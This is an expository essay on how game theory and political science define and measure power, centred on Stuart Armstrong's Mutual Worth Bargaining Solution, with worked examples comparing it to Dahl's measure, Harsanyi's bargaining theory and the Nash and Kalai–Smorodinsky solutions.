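# Power as the ability to change one's own decisions, and how to measure it

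## What does it mean to say that power is the ability to change one's own decisions?

Power is the capacity of a person, group or state to affect what happens. Political scientists, sociologists and economists all use the concept but have never agreed on one definition. Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, suspected that people used the same word for many different things, and he expected scholars to produce a variety of limited theories instead of a single one. Power got little attention in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result depends on the choices of several parties, though that might seem the natural place to make the idea exact. De Luca (2023), in *Power Relations in Game Theory*, quotes the political scientist Steven Brams, who observed that when contracts are not binding, theorists usually assume all players are equally able to influence the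 outcome.

In *Gains from trade* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, looked for a rule for dividing the benefits of a deal between two parties of very unequal strength. The rule needed an account of strength, and he argued that power is visible only through decisions: "if you can't change any of your decisions, you have no power". In a trade, he wrote, each party offers the other access to the points at which it decides, and his rule starts from how much each side would value that access. Being able to change one's decisions can mean several things, and how to measure power depends on which meaning one picks.

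### Players, decisions and outcomes

Two flatmates, Ana and Ben, share a dirty kitchen. On Saturday morning each of them either cleans it or leaves it, without knowing what the other will do. Ana and Ben are *players*. A player is anyone or anything that makes decisions, including a firm or a computer program. Saturday morning is a *decision point* for each of them, a moment when a player chooses one of several available actions. A *strategy* is a plan for every decision point that a player might reach. Ana has only one decision point, so her strategy is either to clean the kitchen or to leave it. The two strategies together determine the outcome. In the table, Ana's number comes first.

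| | Ben cleans | Ben leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cleans** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ana leaves it** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers come from each player's *utility function*, which represents preferences over outcomes and over lotteries between outcomes. Ana likes it best when Ben does all the work (3) and least when she does it all herself (−1). Her 2 for shared work means that she would be indifferent between sharing the work for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of Ben cleaning alone and a one-third chance of a dirty kitchen, since 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales, so doubling all of Ana's numbers and adding five would not change her choices. For the same reason, the table doesn't show whether Ana's 2 is worth as much as Ben's 2.

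Ana does better by not cleaning, whether Ben cleans (3 against 2) or not (0 against −1). Ben faces the same payoffs, so neither cleans and both get 0. This pair of strategies is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Balzer (1992), in *Game Theory and Power Theory*, introduces the same concepts with the original story of two arrested men, but his definition of equilibrium is slightly stricter, requiring that anyone who deviates loses.

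The dirty kitchen is also the *default point*, which is what happens if the players make no deal. The default can differ from the equilibrium. When two people meet to swap goods, Armstrong's default is that each goes home with whatever they brought. He assumes that the problems he studies have a definite default. Each flatmate gets 2 from shared work and 0 from the default, so a deal to clean together is a *Pareto improvement*: at least one player gains and none loses. Armstrong sees Ana as offering to let Ben's preferences count in what she decides on Saturday morning, rather than offering an hour of scrubbing. Ben does the same for her.

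### Changed compared with what?

A reader commenting on Armstrong's essay objected that "change" presupposes a comparison, whereas a player can determine its decision without there being another decision to change it from. Armstrong conceded that he had put the point informally. The objection matters, though the reader called it a nitpick, because a decision can be compared with at least three different things, and who has power depends on which comparison is used.

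One way to read the definition is to compare a player's decision with the other actions available. On this *options* reading, a player can change its decision if it has more than one available action. Ana can change hers, since she could clean or not. Dahl's measure of power, described below, compares two such actions. Empowerment, the amount of information in bits that an agent's actions can carry into its future situation, also depends on the range of actions, and the classical voting indices need only the rules of the vote. Armstrong's own bargaining rule fits this reading too, because it values Ben's decision point to Ana by what she could get if she picked any of his actions for him. It isn't always clear which actions count as available. Ana could physically set fire to the flat, for example, but that would not normally count as one of her options for Saturday. Balzer settles for a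 set somewhere between the actions that a player actually considers and the ones that are physically possible.

We can also compare a player's decision with the one it would have made if it had wanted something else. If Ana had the utility function of someone who enjoys scrubbing, and everything else stayed the same, she would clean. *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) builds on this *preference* reading. It replaces a player's utility function with another player's and computes how far the outcome moves. *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2004) had earlier used small shifts in preferences. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) defines a player's menu as all the outcomes she could bring about by reporting different preferences. Alexander Turner's POWER is a mixed case. It measures how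 well an agent could do on average over many possible goals, so the available actions determine which outcomes the agent can reach, and the hypothetical goals determine how those outcomes are valued.

Finally, one can compare a decision with an earlier one by the same player. For example, if Ana promised on Friday to clean, one can ask whether she can still back out on Saturday. Armstrong's claim would be false on this *revision* reading, since a ruler who signs an irrevocable order exercises power by signing it, even though she cannot take it back. None of the measures above depends on this reading, but it matters for commitment. A player commits by removing or penalising some of their own later options, which sometimes gets them a better deal.

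The options reading and the preference reading can give different answers for the same player. Görlach and Motz describe a game in which two people divide a cake. With probability 0.9, player 1 receives all of it and the game ends. Otherwise player 2 proposes a split, which player 1 can accept or reject, and if player 1 rejects it, nobody gets anything. In equilibrium, player 2 proposes to keep the whole cake and player 1 accepts. Player 1 can therefore expect 90% of the cake, and has two actions, one of which would leave both players with nothing. Görlach and Motz nevertheless assign player 1 a power of zero, because the outcome would be the same even if player 1 wanted player 2 to have everything. A player 1 who preferred that nobody eat would reject the offer, but Görlach and Motz only consider replacing player 1's preferences with those of another player in the game.

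Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reject the preference reading. They argue that power is a generic ability to affect outcomes, which players have whatever they want, so it should be derived from the rules of the game alone. Basteck and Lojkine reply that a player's menu does not depend on her actual preferences, because they hold everyone else's preferences constant and consider all those she might have had. The result therefore still describes what she could do. This reply works for menus, but it is less help to Görlach and Motz, who use the player's actual utility function to measure the size of the change. It also leaves one disagreement unresolved, because a menu does depend on what the other players want. A voter whom all her colleagues oppose has no influence today, but whether she is powerless depends on whether one is interested in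 today's vote or in the voting rule.

### A button with nothing behind it

Suppose a pedestrian at a crossing can press a button or leave it alone, but the lights change every ninety seconds whatever she does. She would press the button if she were in a hurry and not otherwise. She can also decide to press it, then change her mind and walk on. She can change her decision in every sense discussed so far, but she has no power over the lights.

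The outcome must also depend on the decision. Write g(a, b) for the outcome when the player does a and everyone else does b. Given b, the player can make a difference only if she has two actions a and a′ such that g(a, b) ≠ g(a′, b). With the dead button the two sides are equal for every b. Görlach and Motz turn the point into an axiom: a player has zero power if changes in its utility function never affect the outcome. (Balzer's strict definition of equilibrium runs into trouble here. Nobody loses by pressing a dead button or by leaving it alone, so a game that contains one would have no equilibrium at all.)

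Most real decisions are like a button that works some of the time. In a committee of nine that decides by majority, a member's vote changes the result only if the other eight split four to four, which makes her *pivotal*. Basteck and Lojkine say that a pivotal voter's menu is {Yes, No}, while the menu of a voter who is not pivotal has a single entry. A voter with a single entry may still be content, if it is the one she wanted. They mention the slave of a benevolent master, who can live well without any power.

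Bergstra (2018), in *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking*, separates the outcome of a decision from its effects. He treats the outcome as a piece of information, such as a plan or a command, while the effects depend on what other people then do. He adopts the view that a US president's decision can be one part of a political process and have no decisive influence by itself.

The ability to change one's decisions may still be necessary for power, even though it is not sufficient. The argument for Armstrong's view is that a player with only one possible action at every point contributes nothing of its own, so any power exercised through it belongs to whoever settled that action. An example in *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) seems to count against this view. Peasants decide how many hours to work for a landowner, who makes no decision and whose utility is the total number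 of hours worked. The hourly wage is 20 minus that total, and each peasant gains the wage minus 1 for each hour worked. If four peasants care only for themselves, each works 3.8 hours, for a total of 15.2 and a wage of 4.8. If they instead give the landowner's utility the same weight as their own, De Luca's formulas yield 4 hours each, for a total of 16 and a wage of 4. The landowner gains, the peasants lose, and De Luca calls the landowner's influence actual power.

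Armstrong could answer that the peasants make all the decisions in the story. They may defer of their own accord, as parents do to a baby, or the landowner may once have made threats or promises, decisions that the model leaves out. De Luca separately calls the ability to threaten and promise "potential power", and his landowner has none of it within the game. Still, Armstrong's claim is partly a choice about how to use the word "power", and anyone who counts a baby's hold over its parents as power will have to reject it.

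### Power to and power over

The pedestrian would like the power *to* change the lights, but much of social science is about power *over* somebody. Who Rules America's *studying power* gives Max Weber's definition of power as the chance of people to realise their own will even against the resistance of others. Basteck and Lojkine distinguish the two by whom an outcome concerns. They call a player's influence on what matters to herself her freedom, and her influence on what matters to others her power over them. If Ana chooses first between a flat's two bedrooms and Ben takes the other, her choice gives her both freedom and power over Ben.

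Power over someone can also mean either influence on their welfare or influence on their behaviour. In the kitchen game, Ana has a good deal of influence on Ben's welfare, because her decision moves his utility from 0 to 3 when he leaves the kitchen alone. But she has no influence on his behaviour, because he leaves the kitchen alone whatever she does.

Dahl was interested in behaviour. On his definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do keep to the right, and anyone who took this for power over them would seem mad. A policeman who sends traffic left or right at a junction where most cars normally go straight on does have power over the drivers. To express the difference as a number, Dahl compared two probabilities:

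M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

Suppose the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television, and with probability 0.1 if he does not. The president's power to get this response from the Senate by this means is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. In Dahl's other example, a student called Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it and the chance stays the same, the professor's power by this means is 0. If the professor threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, the professor's power by that means is 0.98.

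M is 1 when A always gets B to do what B would never have done otherwise, and it can fall as low as −1. A father whose request to mow the lawn always sends his son off swimming, when the boy would have stayed at home, has what Dahl calls negative power. M does not depend on A's intentions. Balzer, following the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, does require intention. In his account, one person exercises power over another by intentionally and fundamentally changing the other's alternatives, understanding of the situation or values, so a driver who accidentally injures a stranger exercises none. Balzer adds that someone *has* power if there are situations in which he could exercise it. Dahl doesn't need this extra step, because M already includes a comparison with the case in which A does not act.

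Dahl held that an actor's power depends on how many people respond and on the range of things the actor can get them to do, as well as on the number M. He found no satisfying way to combine the three. For example, he could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought no one could say which of them had more power without first deciding to treat the two cases as comparable.

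### Players who could not have decided otherwise

Parietti's *On the Concept of Power* calls power the modal concept of politics, meaning that it concerns what is possible. Armstrong's claim therefore faces an old worry about possibility. Suppose Ana is completely predictable, or is a program that always returns the same answer to the same input. Given what she wants and her circumstances, she will leave the kitchen dirty and could never have decided otherwise. It would seem to follow that she has no power, and that nobody has any in a deterministic world.

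On the preference reading, being predictable does not make a player powerless. A thermostat set to 20 degrees is very predictable, but turning the dial to 22 still makes the room warmer. Similarly, we can ask what Ana would do if she had other preferences in an otherwise identical situation, and the answer can be definite. Görlach and Motz rely on predictability. They assume a function that takes everyone's utility functions and returns the probability of each outcome, and they compute power by changing one of the inputs. A player who decides everything by tossing a coin is a better candidate for powerlessness, because her actions vary but her preferences have no effect on them. The reader who objected to the word "change" was close to this view, since he thought the power of decisions lies in serving the player's values.

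Nobody has to show that Ana could have acquired the other preferences. That might affect whether she deserves blame for the state of the kitchen, and it is part of the dispute about free will, which Armstrong acknowledged and set aside.

Predictability is more of a problem for Dahl. If a president appeals on television for every tax bill, there is no record of what the Senate does without an appeal, so nobody can estimate the second probability by counting. Dahl had a similar problem when he, March and Nasatir ranked 34 senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. The records did not show when a senator had done nothing, so they compared how often bills passed when he voted for them with how often they passed when he voted against. A senator who always guesses what the majority will do, and votes with it, comes out at the top of such a ranking, a weakness Dahl himself recognized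 and called the problem of the chameleon. If that senator's preferences changed, the same bills would still pass, so on the preference reading he has no power.

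## How can control over another player's decisions set the terms of a bargain?

Dahl's figure of 0.98 for the professor who threatens to fail Jones measures how much Jones's behaviour changes, but not the costs to anyone involved. John Harsanyi, an economist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on game theory, thought a measure of power had to include those costs. *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (Harsanyi, 1962) added two of them. The *cost of A's power* is what A gives up to gain or use influence over B. The *strength of A's power* is what B would lose by refusing, which is B's incentive to comply.

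Suppose a second professor gets the same response from Jones by offering him ten hours of private tuition if he reads the book. Dahl's measure is 0.98 for both professors. But the first professor only has to send a short email to make the threat, while the second has to give ten hours of tuition. If he doesn't read the book, Jones risks his pass in the first case and only some tuition in the second. The reference article *Interpersonal Power* includes both of Harsanyi's costs in its description of a power relation, along with A's resources, how A uses them and the effect that Dahl measured.

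When only A can influence B, the outcome depends mainly on whether B would be worse off refusing than complying, and whether B's compliance is worth more to A than the effort of getting it. But power is often reciprocal, a point that Rausser, Swinnen and Zusman take up from Harsanyi in *Political Power and Economic Policy*. For example, Jones might be able to complain to the dean. Harsanyi used bargaining theory to develop a different measure of strength for two parties who can put pressure on each other, and in *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations* (1962) he tried to extend it to any number of parties.

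### From two costs to a result

Harsanyi built on John Nash's bargaining theory. The *Nash solution* is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the default point. If A and B can share £10, get nothing without a deal and care only about their own money, the product is x(10 − x), where x is A's share, and it is largest at x = 5.

An older theory of bargaining gives a reason to multiply the players' gains, though Armstrong wrote in *Gains from trade* that the product makes no intrinsic sense. In 1930, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described bargaining as a series of concessions, in which the party less willing to risk a breakdown gives way. Suppose A and B are dividing £10. A demands £8 for itself, and B offers A £4. By holding out, A might get £8 instead of £4, so it can tolerate a risk of breakdown of up to (8 − 4)/8 = 50%. B would get £6 from its own proposal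 and £2 from A's, so it can tolerate up to (6 − 2)/6 = 67%. A therefore concedes. The product of the gains is 8 × 2 = 16 under A's proposal and 4 × 6 = 24 under B's, and the party whose proposal has the smaller product always concedes. Repeated concessions lead to the largest product available. *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (Bishop, 1964) credits Harsanyi with showing that Zeuthen's theory and the theory that multiplies gains imply the same settlement.

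Harsanyi's costs enter through the default. Nash's first model took as given what each side gets if talks fail, but as Rausser and Swinnen (2011) explain in *The Harsanyi Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Nash published a second model in 1953 in which the parties choose their threats. Suppose that if talks fail, A can inflict a loss of t on B at a cost of c to itself. A's gain from a deal is now x + c and B's is 10 − x + t. The product is largest when the two gains are equal, so

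x = 5 + (t − c)/2

With t = 4 and c = 1, A gets £6.50. The threat raises A's share only if it would hurt B more than it costs A, and A never has to carry it out.

Rewards work in a similar way. *Intraorganizational Influence Relations and the Optimality of Collective Action* (Zusman and Rausser, 1992) applies Harsanyi's theory to shepherds who share a pasture. Each shepherd chooses a grazing intensity q and receives q(K − Q), where Q is the total intensity for all shepherds and K is the capacity of the pasture. Suppose there are three shepherds and K is 12. If nobody coordinates them, each chooses 3 and receives 9, although each would receive 12 if they all chose 2.

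The shepherds then elect a committee to set the limits. The committee cares about the whole group, but its members also like votes, money and praise, which each shepherd can spend resources to supply. Let w be the amount of reward, as the committee values it, that a shepherd buys with his last unit of spending. The outcome maximises the product of everyone's gains, except that each shepherd ignores how his own grazing affects the others. The limit per shepherd is then 12(1 + w)/(6 + 4w). It is 2 if rewards have no effect on the committee and 2.4 if w is 1, and it approaches 3 as w grows. So w acts as the weight of a shepherd's private interest in the committee's decision. Zusman and Rausser conclude that even a committee that fully shares the group's aims will allow too much grazing.

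All of this assumes that the parties reach an efficient deal and keep it. Bosworth (2022), in *Social Power and Non-cooperative Game Theory*, sees this as a gap in Harsanyi's account, because large groups often fail to coordinate on what would benefit all their members. He argues that where nobody enforces agreements, threats and offers are credible only because some people have a reputation for carrying them out. Armstrong's rule also assumes that the players will keep their agreement.

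### The slug and the galaxy

Armstrong and his colleagues had been looking for a single way to resolve negotiations, and thought it was to maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. Every weighting had problems. The one with the most good properties set each party's worst attainable outcome to 0 and its best to 1, but Armstrong thought it very silly. In his example, the New Republic of the *Star Wars* films, which has all the resources of a galaxy, negotiates with a slug that owns at most one leaf. If both utility functions run from 0 to 1, the slug gets a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production.

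For example, suppose the Republic loses utility in proportion to the share s of the galaxy that it devotes to growing leaves, while the slug's utility is √s, since the first leaves matter most to it. With both utilities scaled from 0 to 1, their sum is (1 − s) + √s. This is largest when s is a quarter, but the Republic would never agree to hand over that much of the galaxy.

The Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution, or MWBS, uses a different scale, whose unit is what access to the other player's decision points is worth. The steps are:

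1. Set each player's utility at the default point to 0.
2. Set each player's utility at its utopia point to 1. The utopia point is the best outcome the player could get if it controlled the other's decisions as well as its own.
3. Add the two rescaled utilities for every possible outcome.
4. Choose the outcome with the highest sum.

Player A's term in the sum is (uₐ − dₐ)/(mₐ − dₐ), where uₐ is A's utility from some outcome, dₐ its utility at the default and mₐ its utility at its utopia point. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten would multiply both the numerator and denominator by ten, so A cannot gain from a change of units.

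The Republic's utopia point is the galaxy plus one leaf, which is hardly better than its default, so mₐ − dₐ is tiny and dividing by it gives the Republic's utility an enormous weight. The slug's utopia point is a galaxy devoted to making leaves, which is so far above its default that its utility gets a minute weight. Suppose one leaf is worth a millionth of the galaxy to the Republic. Ignoring the slug's own leaf, the sum to maximise is now √s − 1,000,000s, and the slug's share falls from a quarter of the galaxy to a quarter of a trillionth.

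The stronger party has less to gain from controlling the weaker one, so its utility gets the larger weight. The rule also limits what either of them can lose. The default is always available and has a sum of 0, so the chosen outcome must have a sum of at least 0. Neither player can score above 1, so neither can score below −1. A player can thus lose at most as much as it would have gained by controlling the other, which for the Republic is one leaf. If the slug has no leaf and nothing else that the Republic wants, mₐ − dₐ is zero and the formula is undefined. However, the weights as the leaf's value shrinks suggest a natural answer for this case: the Republic makes no sacrifice for the slug.

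### Ana's tax forms and Ben's spanner

This example uses the same two flatmates but leaves out the kitchen. Ana could fill in Ben's tax return, which would lower her utility by 2 and raise his by 6. Ben could repair Ana's bicycle, which would lower his utility by 1 and raise hers by 3. By default, neither helps. Ana's utopia point, where Ben repairs the bicycle and she does nothing, is worth 3 to her. Ben's, where Ana fills in the tax return and he does nothing, is worth 6 to him. The MWBS therefore divides Ana's utility by 3 and Ben's by 6.

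| Who helps | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Ana, rescaled | Ben, rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ana | −2 | 6 | −0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Only Ben | 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.17 | 0.83 |
| Both | 1 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

Mutual help has the highest weighted sum, with gains of 1 for Ana and 5 for Ben. Ana's utility has twice the weight of Ben's, yet Ben ends up closer to his utopia point than Ana does to hers. A larger weight makes a player's gains and losses count for more in the sum, but it doesn't guarantee that the player will do better than the other.

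A general result explains the choice. Let cₐ be the cost to Ana of helping and vₐ what control over Ben is worth to her, and let c_b and v_b be the same for Ben. Let p be 1 if Ana helps and 0 if she does not, and let q do the same for Ben. Ana's gain is q·vₐ − p·cₐ and Ben's is p·v_b − q·c_b. If we divide the first by vₐ and the second by v_b, add them and collect the terms, the sum is

p(1 − cₐ/vₐ) + q(1 − c_b/v_b)

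We can maximize the sum by considering each decision separately. Ana should help exactly when cₐ < vₐ, that is, when she loses less by helping than control of Ben is worth to her, and Ben should help when c_b < v_b. Here 2 < 3 and 1 < 6, so both help.

How much Ana's help is worth to Ben does not affect whether she gives it, because each player has only one favour to offer. The tax return is everything Ben could get from controlling Ana, so it counts as 1 for him whether it is worth 6 or 600. With several favours whose costs and benefits add up, Ana does a favour if its value to Ben, as a share of all he could get from her, is larger than its cost to her as a share of vₐ.

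Suppose the tax return has two parts, a main form and a fiddly appendix. If Ana fills in the form, she loses 0.5 and Ben gains 5. If she fills in the appendix, she loses 1.5 and he gains 1. The form provides 5/6 of what Ben could get from Ana, and her loss is 1/6 of what she could get from him, so she fills it in. The appendix provides 1/6 of what Ben could get from her, but her loss would be half of what she could get from him, so she leaves it. Ana now gains 2.5 and Ben 4. The bargain depends on how finely the players can divide their decisions, and it gets more sensitive to the value of each favour as the pieces get smaller.

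### What the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would do

If Ana and Ben can only help or not help, the Nash solution also picks mutual help, since this is the only outcome in which both gain. The answer changes if they can use lotteries. Suppose Ben repairs the bicycle for certain and Ana does the whole tax return with probability p. Ana's expected gain is 3 − 2p and Ben's is 6p − 1. The product (3 − 2p)(6p − 1) is largest at p = 5/6, so the Nash solution gives Ana 4/3 and Ben 4.

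The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another solution in 1975. Their rule sets the default to 0 and each player's best outcome to 1, as the MWBS does, but then selects the highest point at which both players have the same score. Ana's score is (3 − 2p)/3 and Ben's is (6p − 1)/6. These are equal at p = 0.7, where Ana gets 1.6 and Ben gets 3.2. Each is then 53% of the way to utopia.

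For the MWBS, the sum of the two scores is 5/6 + p/3. This is highest at p = 1, so the MWBS still picks gains of 1 and 5 when lotteries are allowed. Ana would prefer either of the other two solutions, and Ben would prefer the MWBS. Armstrong accepts that players who know their situation will want whichever rule favours them. He argues for adding the scores because players often don't know whom they will meet. If Ana were equally likely to end up in her own position or in Ben's, her average score would be 0.58 under the MWBS, 0.56 under the Nash solution and 0.53 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The highest sum always gives the highest average when the two positions are equally likely, so the argument depends on whether they really are, which readers of his essay disputed.

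Armstrong also objects that the Nash solution takes no account of relative power and would stay the same if one player had no decision points. He is right that once the default and the possible outcomes are fixed, who controls which decision doesn't affect the product. But a powerless player doesn't necessarily do well out of the Nash solution. If Ana makes all the decisions and by default does what is best for herself, no other outcome is an improvement for her, so the Nash solution leaves everything as it is. Harsanyi's threats also show that the default can carry a lot of information about power. Armstrong excludes threats by assuming that the default is settled before the bargaining begins. For him, a threat makes the default worse and an offer improves on it. So the power in Harsanyi's threats comes from the harm A could do to B, while the power reflected in the MWBS weights comes from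 the good each player could do for the other.

### Adding up relative gains

The MWBS belongs to a family of rules known as *relative utilitarianism*. Like classical utilitarianism, these rules add up everyone's utility, but they first scale each person's utility to a common range because there is no common unit. The family has two branches, which Peitler (2023) surveys in *Rational Bargaining*. One concerns how to combine many people's preferences into one social preference, and Peitler lists Dhillon and Mertens (1999) and Segal (2000) among its contributors. The other concerns bargaining and includes a default outcome if the parties don't agree. Cao (1982) found conditions that the bargaining rule must satisfy, but no set of conditions that only this rule satisfies. Pivato (2009) found such a set by placing conditions on preferences over bargaining rules, and Baris (2018) found another.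 Peitler interprets Baris's main condition as requiring the plans parties make before they learn what they can bargain over to be consistent with the plans they make afterwards.

The first branch usually uses the 0-to-1 scale that Armstrong rejected for the slug. His own scale starts at the default, so it belongs to the second branch.

Peitler reaches the bargaining rule from a different starting point. An arbitrator must give an indivisible object to one of two people, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both require a coin flip. An arbitrator with ordinary preferences over lotteries values the coin flip at the average of the two outcomes, which cannot exceed both. The arbitrator might therefore be indifferent between the coin flip and the two direct awards, but cannot strictly prefer the coin flip to both. Peitler concludes that the two solutions are not rational in this sense.

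He turns the point into an axiom called *no benefit of randomization*: if the rule selects an outcome when lotteries are impossible, it must still select that outcome when they become possible. Five more axioms go with it:

- **Convexity.** If lotteries are possible and the rule selects two outcomes, it also selects every lottery between them.
- **Pareto optimality.** The rule never selects an outcome if a Pareto improvement on it is available.
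- **Invariance.** The units of the players' utility functions make no difference.
- **Weak symmetry.** If the players' positions are interchangeable and the rule selects an outcome, it also selects the mirror image.
- **Weak independence.** Removing outcomes that the rule would not have selected does not affect the choice, as long as every player's best outcome keeps the same value.

Nash used a stronger version of the last axiom, without the condition about best outcomes. Peitler needs the condition because the best outcomes fix the scale. If one of them is removed, the remaining outcomes have to be rescaled, and the arbitrator may reasonably see them differently.

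Only one rule satisfies all six axioms. It rescales each player's utility so that the default is 0 and their best outcome is 1, then selects whatever has the highest sum. The proof for two players starts with a symmetric problem whose possible outcomes are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, x) and (x, 1), for some x between 0 and 1. Only the last two are Pareto optimal, and they are mirror images, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must select both. If lotteries are added, no benefit of randomization implies that the rule still selects both, and convexity implies that it also selects every lottery between them. These lotteries form a straight line on which the two utilities add up to 1 + x.

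For any other problem in which each player's best outcome is 1, we can choose x so that 1 + x is the highest sum available. All the problem's outcomes then lie inside the symmetric problem with lotteries, and at least one is on the line. By weak independence, the rule selects exactly the outcomes on the line, which are the ones with the highest sum. Invariance extends the result to problems with other units.

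People will disagree with this over the coin flip. Many find it fair to give both people a chance at the object, and some theorists would give up rational preferences over lotteries to keep that fairness. Peitler replies that participants may value a public coin flip as a procedure, that an indifferent arbitrator can use one to break a tie, and that it guards against a biased arbitrator. He thinks the coin has little appeal apart from these reasons, and he notes that the American Arbitration Association decides clearly for one side in over 94.5% of its cases.

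The reply is convincing for an arbitrator but less convincing for two people who bargain without one. Ana strictly prefers the Nash solution's lottery to doing the tax return for certain, and that preference is not irrational. We would need a further argument to show that a deal between two people should look like the choice of a single rational person. Invariance also has a drawback, as Peitler points out. If the object is worth $100 to one person and $50 to the other, the arbitrator has to treat it as if it were worth $50 to both. Peitler recommends unscaled sums when the units are meaningful, as when they express willingness to pay.

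### Deals that leave someone worse off

Peitler's rule adds up utilities in the same way as the MWBS, but it considers only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than the default. In the example, this excludes a free repair, which would leave Ben at −1. Ana's best outcome becomes a repair in return for a one-in-six chance of the tax return, which leaves Ben at 0 and Ana at 8/3. Ben's best outcome falls from 6 to 16/3 for the same reason. Both numbers shrink by the same proportion, so the relative weights stay the same and the result is still mutual help.

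The rules give different results if Ana loses 4 instead of 2 by doing the tax return. This is more than the 3 that control of Ben is worth to her, so under the MWBS she doesn't help. Ben still helps, because he loses 1 by helping and control of Ana is worth 6 to him. Ana gains 3 and Ben loses 1. Armstrong allows such deals because a player who doesn't know which side it will be on can expect to gain more than it loses, but he mentions a variant of the rule that excludes them.

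Peitler's restriction rules out this deal. Without lotteries, every remaining departure from the default hurts somebody, so nothing happens. With lotteries, Ben can repair the bicycle in return for a chance, between 1/6 and 3/4, that Ana does the tax return. All these deals have the same sum, so the rule selects all of them, including the ones that give Ben or Ana none of the gain. The same thing happens when two people who care only about the expected amount of money divide a dollar. Peitler accepts this because for him fairness means giving both people equal consideration, and a rule that allows either person to get the whole gain does that.

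Armstrong thinks the scale from default to best outcome reflects the players' power, while Peitler thinks it gives them equal consideration. To represent bargaining power, Peitler multiplies each player's rescaled utility by an extra weight, and these extra weights add up to 1. With the original costs and lotteries allowed, Ana does the tax return for certain if her extra weight is below 0.6. Above 0.6, she does it with probability 1/6, which is just enough to leave Ben no worse off than he would be without a deal.

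## Does bargaining by mutual worth give acceptable deals, and can it be cheated?

The MWBS gives the stronger player's utility a larger weight, so when two players are almost equally strong, a small difference in strength can decide who gets everything. Suppose Ana has $1,000 and Ben has $1,100. Each values every dollar the same, and all they can do for each other is hand over money. Control of Ben would bring Ana $1,100, while control of Ana would bring Ben $1,000. The rule therefore divides Ana's gains by 1,100 and Ben's by 1,000, so a dollar adds slightly more to the sum when Ben has it. The sum is highest when Ben has all $2,100. If Ana had started with $101 more, the rule would have given her everything instead.

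In the comments on *Gains from trade*, Wei Dai pointed out that when both players value money linearly, the possible outcomes lie on a straight line, and a rule that maximises a sum will almost always pick one end of it. Armstrong agreed that the rule does this. Wei Dai preferred rules like the Nash solution, which tend to pick a point nearer the middle. Armstrong replied that utility functions already include a player's dislike of risk, so a player who is equally likely to end up at either end should care only about the average, and moving to the middle would not improve that. He also expected long straight lines to be rare, because people usually value each additional unit of a good less than the one before.

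The richer player doesn't always win. In one of Armstrong's examples, which he called artificial, Ben would mind losing his $1,100 only half as much as he would enjoy gaining Ana's $1,000, while Ana would mind losing her money exactly as much as she would enjoy gaining his. After rescaling, giving everything to Ana scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and giving everything to Ben scores 1 − 1 = 0, so Ana gets all the money. The charge that the rule always favours the powerful is therefore wrong, but one player still ends up with nothing.

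Another reader described a treasure hunt in which the players do create something together. Suppose Ben could recover a third of the treasure alone, Ana could recover none, and together they could recover all of it. Control of Ana is worth two-thirds of the treasure to Ben, and control of Ben is worth the whole treasure to Ana, so Ben's utility gets one and a half times the weight of Ana's. Ana receives an object only if its share of the total value is at least one and a half times as large to her as to him. If they have the same tastes, Ben gets everything, including the two-thirds he could not have recovered without her.

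Armstrong replied that if Ben could recover very little alone, the weights would be nearly equal and Ana would get the things she particularly liked. If Ben could recover most of it alone, Ana would be contributing little anyway. This argument works when tastes differ a lot. But the reader pointed out that when the stakes are small and the goods are interchangeable, people's preferences are close to linear and very similar. Many everyday bargains over money are like this.

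### The advantage of being easily satisfied

Wei Dai's other example gives each player one unit of some resource. Ana values every unit equally. Ben values his first unit as much as she does, but between 1 and 1.9 units he values the resource a ninth as much per unit, and beyond 1.9 he doesn't value it at all. Control of Ana would raise Ben's utility by 0.9/9 = 0.1, while control of Ben would raise Ana's by 1, so the rule multiplies Ben's utility by ten. Between 1 and 1.9 units, each extra unit now counts as 10/9 for him and 1 for her. Ben therefore receives 1.9 units and Ana keeps 0.1, although she values the 0.9 units she gives up nine times as much as he does.

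Armstrong accepted the calculation and attributed the result to Ben's low utopia point. He added that a sudden jump in utility could help Ana in the same way. If her utility jumped to 2 at 1.05 units and stayed there, the rule would give her 1.05 units and leave Ben with 0.95.

Another comment argued that if everyone used the MWBS, people would benefit from caring very little about anything outside their own control. Control of others would be worth almost nothing to such a person, so the rule would give their remaining preferences enormous weight. Armstrong replied that a player who can gain little can also lose little. That is true, but it protects the two players very unequally. In the example, Ben can lose at most a tenth of his unit, while Ana can lose all of hers.

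### An offer that would help both players

The rule can also make a player turn down a gift. Suppose Ana has 11 sacks of grain, Ben has 10, and both value grain linearly. The MWBS gives Ana all 21. A stranger now offers Ana 5 extra sacks on condition that Ben gets 7. If she accepts, she will have 16 sacks and Ben will have 17, so the rule will give all 33 to Ben. She therefore refuses, even though for any division of 21 sacks, some division of 33 would leave both of them better off.

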